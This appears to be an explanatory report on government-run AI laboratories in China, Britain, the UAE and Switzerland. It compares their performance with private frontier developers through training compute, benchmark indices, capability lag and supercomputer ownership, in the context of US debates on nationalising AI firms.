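# State-run AI laboratories outside the United States: what their record shows about government capacity

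## State-run AI laboratories and the question they bear on

A state-run AI laboratory is a research body that a government created, or that it mainly funds and steers, whatever its legal form. Chinese provinces and cities have founded such laboratories since 2017. Britain has a testing institute inside a government department and a charity that depends on public research grants. The United Arab Emirates, Switzerland and Singapore have each paid for large language models, the systems that produce text and computer code in products such as ChatGPT. State-owned companies in China have also trained such models.

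The most capable AI models come from outside state-run laboratories. Frontier developers, meaning organisations that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, are mostly private American firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In 2026, Americans began to debate politically whether a government could keep up with these firms if it ran frontier AI development itself. Most people in the debate argue from general views of what governments are good at, although several governments have already tried some version of running AI development themselves.

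### Proposals to put AI development under the state

Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that if the two companies never earn enough to satisfy shareholders and collapse, the federal government should take them over and split each in two. Product development would become a public agency modelled on the American national laboratories and overseen by Congress, while the data centres would operate like electricity or water utilities. Staff would move to civil-service pay, and anyone unhappy with that could leave. Schneier and Sanders cite Switzerland, Spain and Singapore as countries that already operate public AI laboratories, but do not say how those laboratories have performed.

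That omission matters because Schneier and Sanders also say frontier models lose their value within months, once a newer model appears. A public laboratory would have to replace its models just as often, with lower pay and probably less computing power, since they also want to limit training according to its cost and public benefit. They might answer that joining the race is a mistake. They dismiss the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, which they take to mean supplanting humans, and want models that are open and useful. A laboratory with that aim could accept some delay, though perhaps only up to a point.

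Jeremy Nighohossian, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, takes the opposite side in the Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026). He opposes a government-built "public option" model, which the commentator Ezra Klein had proposed, and Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for public ownership of AI companies. "A government AI would be obsolete before it was finished," he writes. He argues that the state would have to bid for the same scarce chips and engineers as the richest companies in history. Legislators would fight over data-centre sites and attach conditions about union labour or American-made equipment, and each new president could change which sources and values the model favours. His evidence is the failed launch of Healthcare.gov, the federal health-insurance website, and the tax authority's expensive effort to replace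 old software. Because both are administrative systems, they are decent evidence about federal procurement but weak evidence about a research laboratory with its own director and payroll.

Some advocates want to nationalise AI companies without waiting for a market collapse. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. On this argument, whether a state-run laboratory can keep up is secondary, at least until a foreign rival gets ahead.

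Others expect governments to take control without taking ownership, a process called soft nationalisation. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, from mid-2026, describes it as already under way in the United States and lays out three stages. The government first demands visibility, through reports, model evaluations and notice of large computing clusters. Later it attaches conditions to particular training runs and releases. Eventually it draws the companies into classified work and claims priority on hardware and power. Outright seizure becomes a serious option only if all of this fails, or after a crisis. An executive order of June 2026 fits the early part of this sequence. It set up a voluntary 30-day channel through which developers can give federal agencies access to a model before its release. If the forecast is right, a government needs people who can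 judge a frontier model more than it needs people who can build one, and Britain's testing institute would be a more useful precedent than any of the Chinese laboratories.

The Cairo Review also carries a prediction that a nationalised Chinese laboratory could fall behind, even with privileged access to state computing power, if its best researchers left, its work slowed, or it came to answer mainly to a bureaucracy.

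Not long ago, informed observers expected nearly the reverse. *The Future of State-Sponsored AI Research in China* (2023), published in The Diplomat shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, blamed the weak showing of China's technology companies on their in-house laboratories, which existed to raise the profits of other business units. It therefore predicted that state laboratories would make the technological leaps and companies would turn them into products, and it compared the effort to the Apollo programme. Around the end of 2024, the *Profile* of the Shanghai AI Laboratory from MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China, still called state-backed laboratories "frontrunners" in the country's advanced AI development. The forecasts on both sides are specific enough to check.

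### Four institutional forms

The word "state-run" covers bodies with very different owners, budgets and pay rules.

Several of China's best-known state laboratories are new-type research institutions. *Guangdong's New R&D Institutes* (Conlé, 2024) traces the form to 1995, when the government of Shenzhen and Tsinghua University in Beijing founded an institute for applied research. Other cities copied it, and by June 2023 Guangdong province alone recognised 277 such institutions. The Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *Guiding Opinions on Promoting the Development of New-Style Research and Development Institutions* (2019) turned this local practice into national policy. Under these guidelines, an institution is an independent legal entity and can register as a non-profit, a public institution or a company. Its money comes from its founders' investment, research grants, government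 purchases and the sale of technology and services. It should recruit openly and pay market wages, and it may reward inventors with shares or a cut of the income. In Guangdong, according to Conlé, even the public ones are outside the state staffing system that governs posts in ordinary public institutions, and they have no guarantee of state funding. Beijing appears more generous. The Beijing Municipal Government's *10 New-Type R&D Institutions Give Rise to a Beijing Model* (2026) promises researchers long-term, stable support and more say over how they spend it.

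It is harder to say who owns these institutions. The Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology lets whoever established an institution dissolve it, puts funders on the board that selects its head and reviews salaries, and requires it to have a Communist Party organisation. The preface to the English translation of the guidelines calls the institutions "not state-run", which is fair as a contrast with older ministry institutes. But the Guangdong and Shenzhen governments set up one of them, Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, in 2018. MERICS's *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization* describes it both as a new-type institution and as the property of the provincial government. Since the province founded and owns the laboratory, it is state-run in any ordinary sense, however freely it hires.

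That freedom was useful early on. Beijing's science commission and one of the city's districts launched the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) in November 2018. In April 2019, BAAI announced that it would support 100 scientists a year until 2021. Each would receive more than 500,000 yuan a year, then about $75,000, according to Xinhua's *Beijing to support 100 AI talents each year* (2019).

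A state-owned enterprise is a company whose controlling owner is a government. China Telecom, one of China's three big telephone operators, trades on the Hong Kong stock exchange, but its controlling shareholder is a group that belongs to the central government. The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission, or SASAC, acts as owner on the government's behalf. The company's money comes from customers, and its *Announcement of Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* gives operating revenues of 529.6 billion yuan. SASAC influences how such companies spend their money. It has told centrally owned firms to double their spending on basic research by 2030, according to Yang's *China orders central state-owned enterprises to double spending on basic research*.

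These companies look weakest on pay. Caixin's *China’s State-Owned Financial Institutions Brace for Pay Cuts* (2025) describes a government push to cap the annual pay of chiefs of central state firms at about 1 million yuan ($140,000) and to stop subordinates from earning more than their superiors. Heads of market-oriented subsidiaries can earn up to three times the cap. The story concerns banks and brokerages, and an AI unit might well get an exemption. Without one, the two rules together would limit what a state company could offer a leading researcher to an amount that is low by the standards of frontier developers.

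The publicly funded academic or charitable institute is more familiar in Europe. Britain's example is the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, which a group of universities and a public research council founded in 2015. It is a charity governed by trustees and has no shareholders. Most of its core money comes from public research funding, with some from university and industry partners. It can set its own salaries, but its grant income limits how far it can raise them, and its jobs are usually compared with university posts.

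A unit inside a ministry is the least independent form of state-run laboratory. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has no separate legal status, and is funded from the department's budget. Its staff are civil servants on government pay scales, with extra allowances for technical specialists. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes that the US Department of Commerce rely instead on a federally funded research and development centre, which the government pays for and an outside organisation runs under contract. It argues that such a centre, unlike a traditional government office, can recruit from the same pools as industry.

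Outside contractors run nearly all of the US Department of Energy's national laboratories, and most of the people who work there are not civil servants. Schneier and Sanders's proposal combines the national-laboratory model with civil-service pay, so it gives up one of the features that have helped those laboratories hire.

### Technical terms

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Training adjusts the numbers inside it, called parameters or weights, and big models have hundreds of billions of them or more. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. During training, the model assigns probabilities to the next token in a passage, and the training software then shifts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

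The calculations run on accelerators, chips built for AI work, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Huawei's Ascend series. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that go into a model. A common rule of thumb estimates it as

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are used to make the model's prediction, and about four are used to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 200 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text needs about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If one accelerator sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a thousand of them would take roughly 35 days to train the model.

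A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its parameters into blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The formula should therefore count only the parameters used for each token. If our 200-billion-parameter model used 20 billion for each token, its training would take about a tenth of the computation, so a large parameter count in an announcement can be a poor guide to the computing power used to train a model.

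An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Releasing a model this way spreads a laboratory's work widely but makes it harder to assign credit, because another laboratory can build on those parameters and release the result under a new name. MERICS noted that many Chinese models from 2023 onwards built on designs such as Llama, from the American company Meta.

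### Limits of the comparison

Only about a dozen institutions can be compared, more than half of them in China, so a single unusual director or budget can skew the comparison. None of them began as a leading private firm that a government then took over. A nationalised OpenAI would already have staff, chips and models, whereas Peng Cheng Laboratory had to assemble all three. The foreign record is therefore better evidence about building a public laboratory, as Klein's public option would require, than about keeping a nationalised firm at the frontier.

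The laboratories also have different missions, so the measure of their success needs to be chosen with some care. The UK AI Security Institute tests other organisations' models and does not try to build a frontier model itself. Guangdong's rules, as Conlé summarises them, give new-type institutions the four jobs of doing research, turning research into products, incubating local companies and attracting talent. An institute could do well at three of these and never train a notable model. *AI Politics Is Local*, published by DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, observed that the Beijing plan behind BAAI had no specific stated goals, which would make its success difficult to judge.

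Governments choose where to put these laboratories for political reasons, and in China the sponsor is often a city or province with its own industries in mind. Many of Guangdong's institutes went to cities with money and factories because those cities had little research. When an institute in such a city lags, its location may explain as much as its ownership. Location can also make state ownership look more effective than it is, since a city such as Beijing can surround its laboratories with the country's best universities.

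Chinese laboratories also work under American controls on advanced chips, which according to MERICS began in October 2022 and were extended a year later. Private Chinese developers face the same controls, so they are a fairer comparison than the American companies. The comparison is still imperfect, because the US Commerce Department put BAAI on its Entity List in March 2025, and only some private Chinese developers are on that list. American suppliers need a licence to serve the organisations on it.

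## How a public laboratory can be measured against a private developer

Comparing organisations within one country roughly accounts for the chip controls, but analysts still have to choose what to compare. They look at the computing power behind a model, its test scores, how many months it trails the leaders, how often people download it, the papers its makers publish, what it cost, and whether it did the job its sponsor wanted. A laboratory can do well on one measure and badly on another, and it will advertise the one on which it does well.

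### Training compute

Training compute puts models from different countries and years on one scale. In symbols, the rule of thumb for estimating it is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Two of the six operations go into the prediction. The other four arise as the training software works backwards through the layers to trace the error. For each parameter it calculates how the error would change if the parameter changed, which shows how to adjust it. It also calculates how the error would change if the number that the parameter multiplies changed, and passes that result back to the previous layer. Each of these calculations takes one multiplication and one addition. The estimate ignores the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the passage, and anything the software calculates twice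 to save memory.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1*, describe how China Telecom trained a family of models with 115 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, using 8,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips. Every parameter in these models works on every token, so N is the full 115 billion:

C ≈ 6 × (115 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) = 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

For a mixture-of-experts model, N has to be the number of active parameters. The V3 model from DeepSeek, a private company in Hangzhou, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly half of China Telecom's figure. Using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would overstate the computation eighteenfold. The 1.75 trillion parameters that BAAI announced for WuDao 2.0 in 2021 misled people in a similar way.

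State-run laboratories often publish enough to estimate a model's training compute, as Peng Cheng Laboratory did for PengCheng.Mind, but private developers often do not. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, lists 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GLM-4, from the private Chinese firm Zhipu. Its annotator found no published parameter count and used someone else's guess of 200 billion.

Compute is also an input, and some laboratories use it more efficiently than others. DeepSeek-V3 needed half as much computation as TeleChat2.5-115B, one of the China Telecom models, yet it scored higher on three of the four tests in Wang and colleagues' own comparison. The formula also fits newer models less well because of reinforcement learning, in which a developer has the model write many attempts at a problem and rewards the good ones. Each token the model writes takes about two operations per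 active parameter, and developers rarely publish the number of tokens.

### Scores on independent indices

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, and an index combines several benchmarks into one number. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs the Intelligence Index, which is closely watched. As of late 2026, it combines nine benchmarks and gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category. The company tests every model itself under the same conditions, so developers cannot choose the test settings or which models theirs are compared with.

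The tests are mostly in English, and Artificial Analysis reports multilingual results separately. This disadvantages a laboratory whose government paid for a model in the national language. The total score can also hide uneven performance across categories. Large 4, a model from the French company Mistral, scores 26.0 overall, but its category scores range from 13.0 to 40.6 (Raschka 2026, *AA Intelligence Index*).

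Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable. Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 63 points in August 2026 and at 51 on the version it introduced in September, although the model had not become worse. Rankings also change quickly. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported that Google's best model ranked tenth at the start of September. By the end of October, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first.

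Epoch AI gets round the need for every model to take the same tests. Its Capabilities Index uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which resembles the statistics that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. In the form that Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes, each model m has a capability C_m and each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b. The expected score is

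σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and α_b is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score one half. The method can place two models on one scale even if they have no test in common, provided that other models link their tests. This is handy for state-run laboratories, whose models often have results only on older benchmarks, although an estimate from three or four scores is shaky.

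Arena (2026) instead relies on votes from users, who compare answers from two models and pick the better one. By 22 November 2026, they had cast more than 9.2 million votes on 427 models. The results are a good guide to which chatbots people like, but a poor measure of a model's ability to do research.

### The late-2026 frontier and the state-run laboratories

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Neon third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*). The best Chinese open-weight models are some months behind. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) cites independent assessments that put the leading Chinese systems three to eight months behind the best closed American models in mid-2026.

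Few state-run laboratories appear near the top of any independent capability index. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* lists the twelve leading open-weight models with more than 150 billion parameters. All twelve come from nine private Chinese firms, including Moonshot AI, Tencent, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Artificial Analysis' equivalent list for medium-sized models, *Comparisons of Medium Open Source AI Models (40B-150B)*, includes no state-run laboratory.

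The exception is the Institute of Foundation Models at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), which the government of Abu Dhabi founded. In September 2026, MBZUAI released K2 Horizon, a set of six models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters (MBZUAI, 2026). The largest scores 31 on the Intelligence Index, against a median of 18 for large open-weight models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B*. It is not among the top twelve models in its class.

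The smaller K2 models do better. In Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*, which uses a different scale, the 36-billion-parameter version scores 281 and the leader 306. Only two other models are ahead of it, though one of them, from Alibaba, takes three places because Artificial Analysis tested it at three levels of effort. The 7-billion-parameter K2 scores 263 and beats Google's Gemma 4 31B, which is more than four times its size. On this evidence, the institute's researchers are competitive where computing costs are low. But this is only one laboratory, and the leading firms may not try very hard with small models.

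BAAI, Peng Cheng Laboratory, Shanghai AI Laboratory and China Telecom are missing from all three lists. Some appear in catalogues with other purposes. The OSAI Index, which rates how open models are, includes InternLM from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Falcon from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. A score can also be missing for practical reasons. Switzerland's Apertus 70B has no current Intelligence Index score, and Artificial Analysis notes that the model has no public API through which outside software can use it.

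The absence of state-run laboratories from a list of leading developers is weaker evidence against them than it looks, because many more private firms have tried. Suppose a hundred private firms and ten state-run laboratories had all trained large models, and ownership made no difference to the outcome. The nine best organisations would still all be private about 40 per cent of the time. The absence is stronger evidence if the state-run laboratories had more money and chips than a typical start-up, as the larger Chinese ones probably did.

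### Capability lag

Capability lag is the time between the first model to reach a given score and the laboratory's own model reaching it. If a laboratory releases a model on date D with score S, and T is the earliest date on which any model scored S or more, then

lag = D − T.

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applies this to record-setting open-weight models, with T as the date when a closed model first got there. The lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. By June 2026 it was 3.4 months, when GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

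Lag has an advantage over a gap in points because it depends only on the order of the models, so stretching or squeezing the scale leaves it unchanged. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI capability has no natural unit. Progress looks like a shallow straight line on Epoch AI's index but a steep curve on a plot of the length of tasks that models can complete. A ten-point gap may therefore be small or huge.

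GLM-5.2 reached a score of 51 with a lag of 3.4 months, but Claude Fable 5 already had 60, and the lag does not show how long the remaining nine points would take. Lags from different years also need to be compared with care. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* estimates that open models match the first closed model of each generation in half the time they needed for the previous one, partly because developers train on the output of stronger models. An eight-month lag is therefore a worse result in 2026 than in 2024.

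Lag is an unreliable measure for models with low scores. LLMBase's *Model Comparison* gives Apertus 70B, from September 2025, an intelligence score of 7.7 and the original GPT-4, from March 2023, a score of 12.8. Taken literally, these scores put Apertus at least 29 months behind. But yaroslavvb warns that today's difficult tests barely distinguish between weak models. Apertus is slightly ahead of GPT-4 on LLMBase's separate reasoning score, and the large difference is in coding, where Apertus scores 1.9 and GPT-4 13.1.

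### A worked example: China Telecom's T1-115B

In July 2025, Wang and colleagues wrote that T1-115B, China Telecom's model for long step-by-step reasoning, outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini and GPT-4o. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and o1-mini in September 2024. Judging by those dates, China Telecom appeared to be ten to fourteen months behind OpenAI.

The detailed results complicate this. The GPT-4o in the comparison is a later version, from November 2024, which would make the gap eight months. Wang and colleagues compare it with TeleChat2.5-115B, a related model that answers without long reasoning, rather than with T1. T1 scores higher than GPT-4o on three of the four tests and 0.03 points lower on the other. It also scores higher than o1-mini on all three tests for which there are figures.

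The lag is measured from the first model that did at least as well as T1, so it cannot be determined just by showing that T1 beat an older model. Wang and colleagues tested several other models, so their own figures can provide the starting date for each test.

| Test | T1-115B | Earliest model tested that scored at least as high | Released | Lag by July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 94.0 | DeepSeek-R1 (97.2) | January 2025 | 6 months |
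| AlignBench (answers in Chinese) | 8.22 | DeepSeek-R1 (8.43) | January 2025 | 6 months |
| BFCL (use of software tools) | 83.39 | DeepSeek-R1 (88.68) | January 2025 | 6 months |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 80.15 | Qwen2.5-72B (83.70) | September 2024 | 10 months |

These lags are minimums, since a model that Wang and colleagues left out may have reached the same level sooner. Their comparison omits two strong OpenAI models, the full o1, released in December 2024, and its successor o3, released in April 2025. It includes o1-mini, which OpenAI sold as the small, cheap version of its reasoning model. Choosing o1-mini and GPT-4o for the summary let China Telecom report two wins over a famous American company. The summary leaves out DeepSeek-R1, which beat T1 on all four tests. That result appears only in the results table.

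The choice of tests also helped China Telecom. After the first stage of training, Wang and colleagues compared their 115-billion-parameter base model with Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5-72B on nineteen benchmarks. The China Telecom model scored higher on all three mathematics tests but lower on all four programming tests, and lower on eleven of the nineteen overall. The four tests of the finished models include mathematics but not programming, so they cannot confirm Wang and colleagues' claim that the model's programming improved in between, though it may well have.

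Private developers select their comparisons in much the same way, so the problem isn't unique to state ownership. A laboratory can reduce it by using scores measured by someone else. IFM's *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8* uses Artificial Analysis scores for K2 Horizon's rivals where they exist, and the institute's own tests only for the rest.

### Models that the public never sees

All these comparisons use published models, so they understate the leading firms' lead. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones. If a firm finishes a model four months before releasing it, a rival that matches it two months after release appears to be two months behind but is actually six months behind. If the firm never releases the model, the gap doesn't appear in the public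 record. A similar gap was briefly visible in June 2026, when the model with the highest Intelligence Index score, Claude Fable 5, was unavailable for use, according to Artificial Analysis.

State-run laboratories can also hold models back, but they usually have less reason to, because their sponsors are often paying for publication. Private developers' unreleased models matter for proposals for nationalisation. A government that took over one of these firms would get its internal models, whereas a new public laboratory would be trying to match them without knowing how good they were.

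### Downloads, papers and cost

Downloads and derivative models (models that other people build on a released one) measure use. They leave out most frontier models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, because these cannot be downloaded. Download counts also favour small models that run on ordinary computers, and one company's servers may fetch the same file thousands of times. Derivatives are better evidence because somebody had to do work to build them. Two of the twelve leading medium-sized models on Artificial Analysis' list are derivatives. Prime Intellect built INTELLECT-3 on a Zhipu model, and Multiverse Computing built HyperNova on an OpenAI model. Among public models, Apertus was one of the bases for a set of medical models built by researchers at EPFL, the federal technical university in Lausanne, according to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5*. EPFL also helped to build Apertus, so this is partly in-house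 use.

Publication counts tend to overstate how well state-run laboratories compare with private developers. Researchers at state-run laboratories often build careers on papers, while a frontier developer has commercial reasons to keep its best methods secret. Many of these researchers also hold university posts, so one paper can count for both employers. Publication counts may still be the right measure for an institute whose job is basic research.

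Cost per result ought to interest taxpayers most, but it is the hardest figure to obtain. The usual substitute is the number of chip-hours used in the final training run. The Swiss model Apertus 70B took about 6 million, according to a course page by tsamardzic, while Prabhakar and colleagues give 2.788 million for DeepSeek-V3. With 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, Apertus also needed nearly twice as much computation as V3, about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so both teams got roughly 10¹⁸ operations out of each chip-hour, though on different Nvidia chips. The Swiss engineers therefore ran their machines about as well as DeepSeek did, and most of the difference in hours comes from DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design. Chip-hours also leave out salaries, failed experiments and the price of the building, and a public laboratory may get its computing time from a national supercomputer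 without paying a market rate.

### Success at the laboratory's own mission

The Swiss and Abu Dhabi teams set out to build models that anyone can inspect, not to match OpenAI, and they have succeeded. Artificial Analysis also scores openness, giving points for releasing the model, its training data and its code under permissive licences. Apertus, several K2 models and models from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, share the top score of 89 out of 100. GPT-5 nano, one of OpenAI's models, scores 6. EPFL reports that the canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents without sending them to a commercial provider.

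The weakness of this measure is that the laboratory or its sponsor sets the target, sometimes after the results are in. When the founding plan has no specific goals, as DigiChina found with the Beijing plan behind BAAI, almost any outcome can count as success. The measure also needs a comparison with the private alternative. Ticino could have kept its documents just as safe by running a private company's open-weight model on its own computers. The main advantage of Apertus is that outsiders can check its training data, which may be worth a good deal to a government, but not necessarily the price of training a model from scratch.

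### A fair comparison

The cleanest test of state ownership would compare a public and a private laboratory in the same country and year, using the same chips for the same task. Laboratories in the same country have similar wages, export controls and universities. The year has to match because the whole lag between laboratories can be only a few months. China Telecom's T1 and DeepSeek-R1 meet most of these conditions. Both are Chinese reasoning models from 2025, and Wang and colleagues gave them the same tests. The chips differ, since China Telecom used Huawei's and DeepSeek used Nvidia's. Huawei's Pangu Ultra would be a closer match for T1. Huawei, a private company, described in April 2025 how it had trained this 135-billion-parameter model on 8,192 Ascend chips. Huawei still had the advantage of knowing its own hardware, although its engineers also helped China Telecom with the training.

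An outside organisation should run the tests, and the comparison should include ordinary private firms as well as the most successful ones. Comparing every state-run laboratory with DeepSeek alone means comparing a whole group with the best member of a much larger one.

Comparing laboratories with matched chips shows whether a state-run laboratory makes good use of its chips, but not whether the government gave it enough. If governments habitually buy their laboratories too few chips, or buy them too late, that should count in any assessment of state ownership. Anyone deciding whether a government should run frontier development therefore also needs to compare how laboratories perform with the chips, staff and money their owners gave them.

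## Counts across the field: who owns the supercomputers and who builds the models

Few laboratories publish how many chips their government has bought them, so the quickest way to judge state spending on AI computing is to count across the whole field. Researchers have counted the owners of large AI computers, the organisations that register models with Chinese regulators, and the developers of models that experts consider important. Private firms lead by a wide margin in all three counts, although their lead in computers is only a few years old.

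### Ownership of AI supercomputers

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, searched Google for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" in successive 12-day windows from January 2019 to March 2025. They used a language model to extract the name and chip count of every machine from more than 20,000 web pages. This produced about 2,500 candidates, which they checked by hand and combined with existing lists. A system qualified if it stood on one campus, used chips suited to AI and, when it began operating, had at least 1 per cent of the leading machine's performance. Removing duplicates, planned machines and doubtful cases left 470 systems.

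An owner counted as public if it was a government body or a university, and as private if it was a company. Joint ownership counted as mixed, as did private projects that got more than a quarter of their money from a government. Public owners held about 60 per cent of the computing power in 2019 and about 15 per cent in early 2025, while the private share rose from under 40 per cent to about 80. Epoch AI, which maintained the dataset, put the shares in May 2025 at 9 per cent public, 11 per cent mixed and 80 per cent private.

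Pilz and colleagues also list the largest machine at various dates. The table gives computing power as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

| Date | Largest known AI supercomputer | Owner | H100-equivalents | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Summit | US government | 3,500 | $200 million |
| June 2021 | Sunway OceanLight | Chinese state | 6,000 | unknown |
| June 2022 | Frontier | US government | 14,600 | $600 million |
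| June 2023 | Frontier | US government | 14,600 | $600 million |
| June 2024 | GenAI 2024a | Meta | 24,600 | $900 million |
| March 2025 | Colossus | xAI | 200,000 | $7 billion |

So the US government still owned the largest known AI supercomputer in June 2023, three months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, could have trained a large language model quickly. The time a training run takes is

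T = C / (P × u)

where C is the training compute, P the machine's peak speed and u the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice. Frontier's peak is 1.44 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, and Pilz and colleagues assume 40 per cent for u. DeepSeek-V3 needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which would have taken Frontier just under a week. The real time would probably be longer, because Frontier's chips come from AMD and the software for training on Nvidia's is more mature. But even at 10 per cent of peak speed the run would take less than four weeks.

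Epoch AI notes that the American national laboratories use their supercomputers for conventional scientific computing as well as AI research. In 2022 and 2023, then, the American government had a supercomputer that could train a large language model, but it had no project to build one and perhaps lacked the people to do it.

Since then the shortage of computing power has become real. Between 2019 and 2025 the performance of the leading private machines grew 2.7-fold a year and that of the leading public ones 1.9-fold, so the ratio between them grew about eightfold over the six years. The largest public machine in the dataset, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has 22 per cent of the performance of Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's xAI.

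Frontier and El Capitan cost about $600 million each, against an estimated $7 billion for Colossus. El Capitan therefore delivered 22 per cent of Colossus's performance for about 9 per cent of the money, partly because chip makers give national laboratories large discounts. Pilz and colleagues cite reports that Oak Ridge got nearly half off the price of Summit's GPUs, and that companies have historically paid one and a half to two times as much for chips as the laboratories. The difference in value may also be smaller than these figures imply, since their cost estimates could be wrong by a factor of three. If Colossus cost only a third of the estimate, it and El Capitan were about equally good value. Either way, the American government has bought far fewer chips than the companies, but nothing here suggests that it overpays for them, as a reader might expect from Nighohossian's argument about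 bidding against the richest companies in history.

### Errors in the ownership figures

The dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and the coverage is uneven. Pilz and colleagues found about 43 per cent of Meta's chips, less than 4 per cent of the chips Google makes for itself, and none of Apple's. Governments usually announce their machines, so the public share in the dataset, 9 per cent, is probably too high. If the dataset included every public machine, the true public share in May 2025 would have been only 1 or 2 per cent (9 per cent of the 10 to 20 per cent covered).

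Epoch AI gives a range of 5 to 16 per cent for the public share, which it calculated by drawing 1,000 random samples from its own list and recalculating the shares each time. The range shows how much the result depends on a few large machines, but it cannot correct for machines that companies do not disclose.

Missing Chinese machines could instead make the estimate of the public share too low. China stopped submitting systems to the Top500, the standard ranking of supercomputers, in 2022, and Chinese announcements often leave out the type or number of chips. Epoch AI lists one public Chinese system, anonymised like all the Chinese entries, with about 200,000 chips and 80 megawatts of power. It has no performance figure, so the shares exclude it. Its chips may be weak, but including a machine of that size could noticeably raise the public share.

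State-owned companies are harder to classify. A company such as China Telecom is private under the rule about owners, but could count as mixed under the rule about funding. Epoch AI put the planned data centres of Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, in the mixed category. Outsiders cannot check how it classified the Chinese telephone operators, because it removed the names of Chinese owners. Counting state-owned companies as part of the state would therefore move some of the mixed category, and possibly some of the private one, into the public share.

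### Ownership in 2026

Epoch AI has since retired the dataset, so the series of public and private shares ends in May 2025. It now directs readers to a database of individual AI data centres. In April 2026 it also announced a separate dataset on the owners of AI chips (*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026). For this dataset, Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips each manufacturer has sold and assigns them to buyers, using company accounts and analysts' estimates. Because the count is based on sales, it includes chips in data centres that nobody has announced.

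Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch's data have no category for governments, but the remaining 29 per cent must include xAI, every Chinese buyer and dozens of smaller cloud companies, so governments must own much less than that.

Sales that Nvidia reports as "sovereign AI" made up about 15 per cent of its data-centre revenue in 2025. The term refers to computing projects that governments outside the United States promote in their national interest, but Epoch AI found that companies own most of them. Its "China" category likewise covers buyers based in China, whoever owns them.

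The largest sites now cost more than past government budgets could cover. Companies own all five of the largest AI data centres that Epoch AI lists. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, an October 2026 entry on an Amazon site in Indiana, puts the site's capital cost at $39.3 billion and its capacity at 818,000 H100-equivalents. The cost is about 65 times the price of El Capitan, although it may include buildings and power equipment as well as chips.

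Epoch AI calculates that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, a government that ordered a machine to match today's record and opened it 21 months later would have an eighth of the new record. This growth is the most plausible basis for Nighohossian's prediction that a government AI would be obsolete before it was finished. Private builders also face construction delays, but they plan for the growth by ordering in stages.

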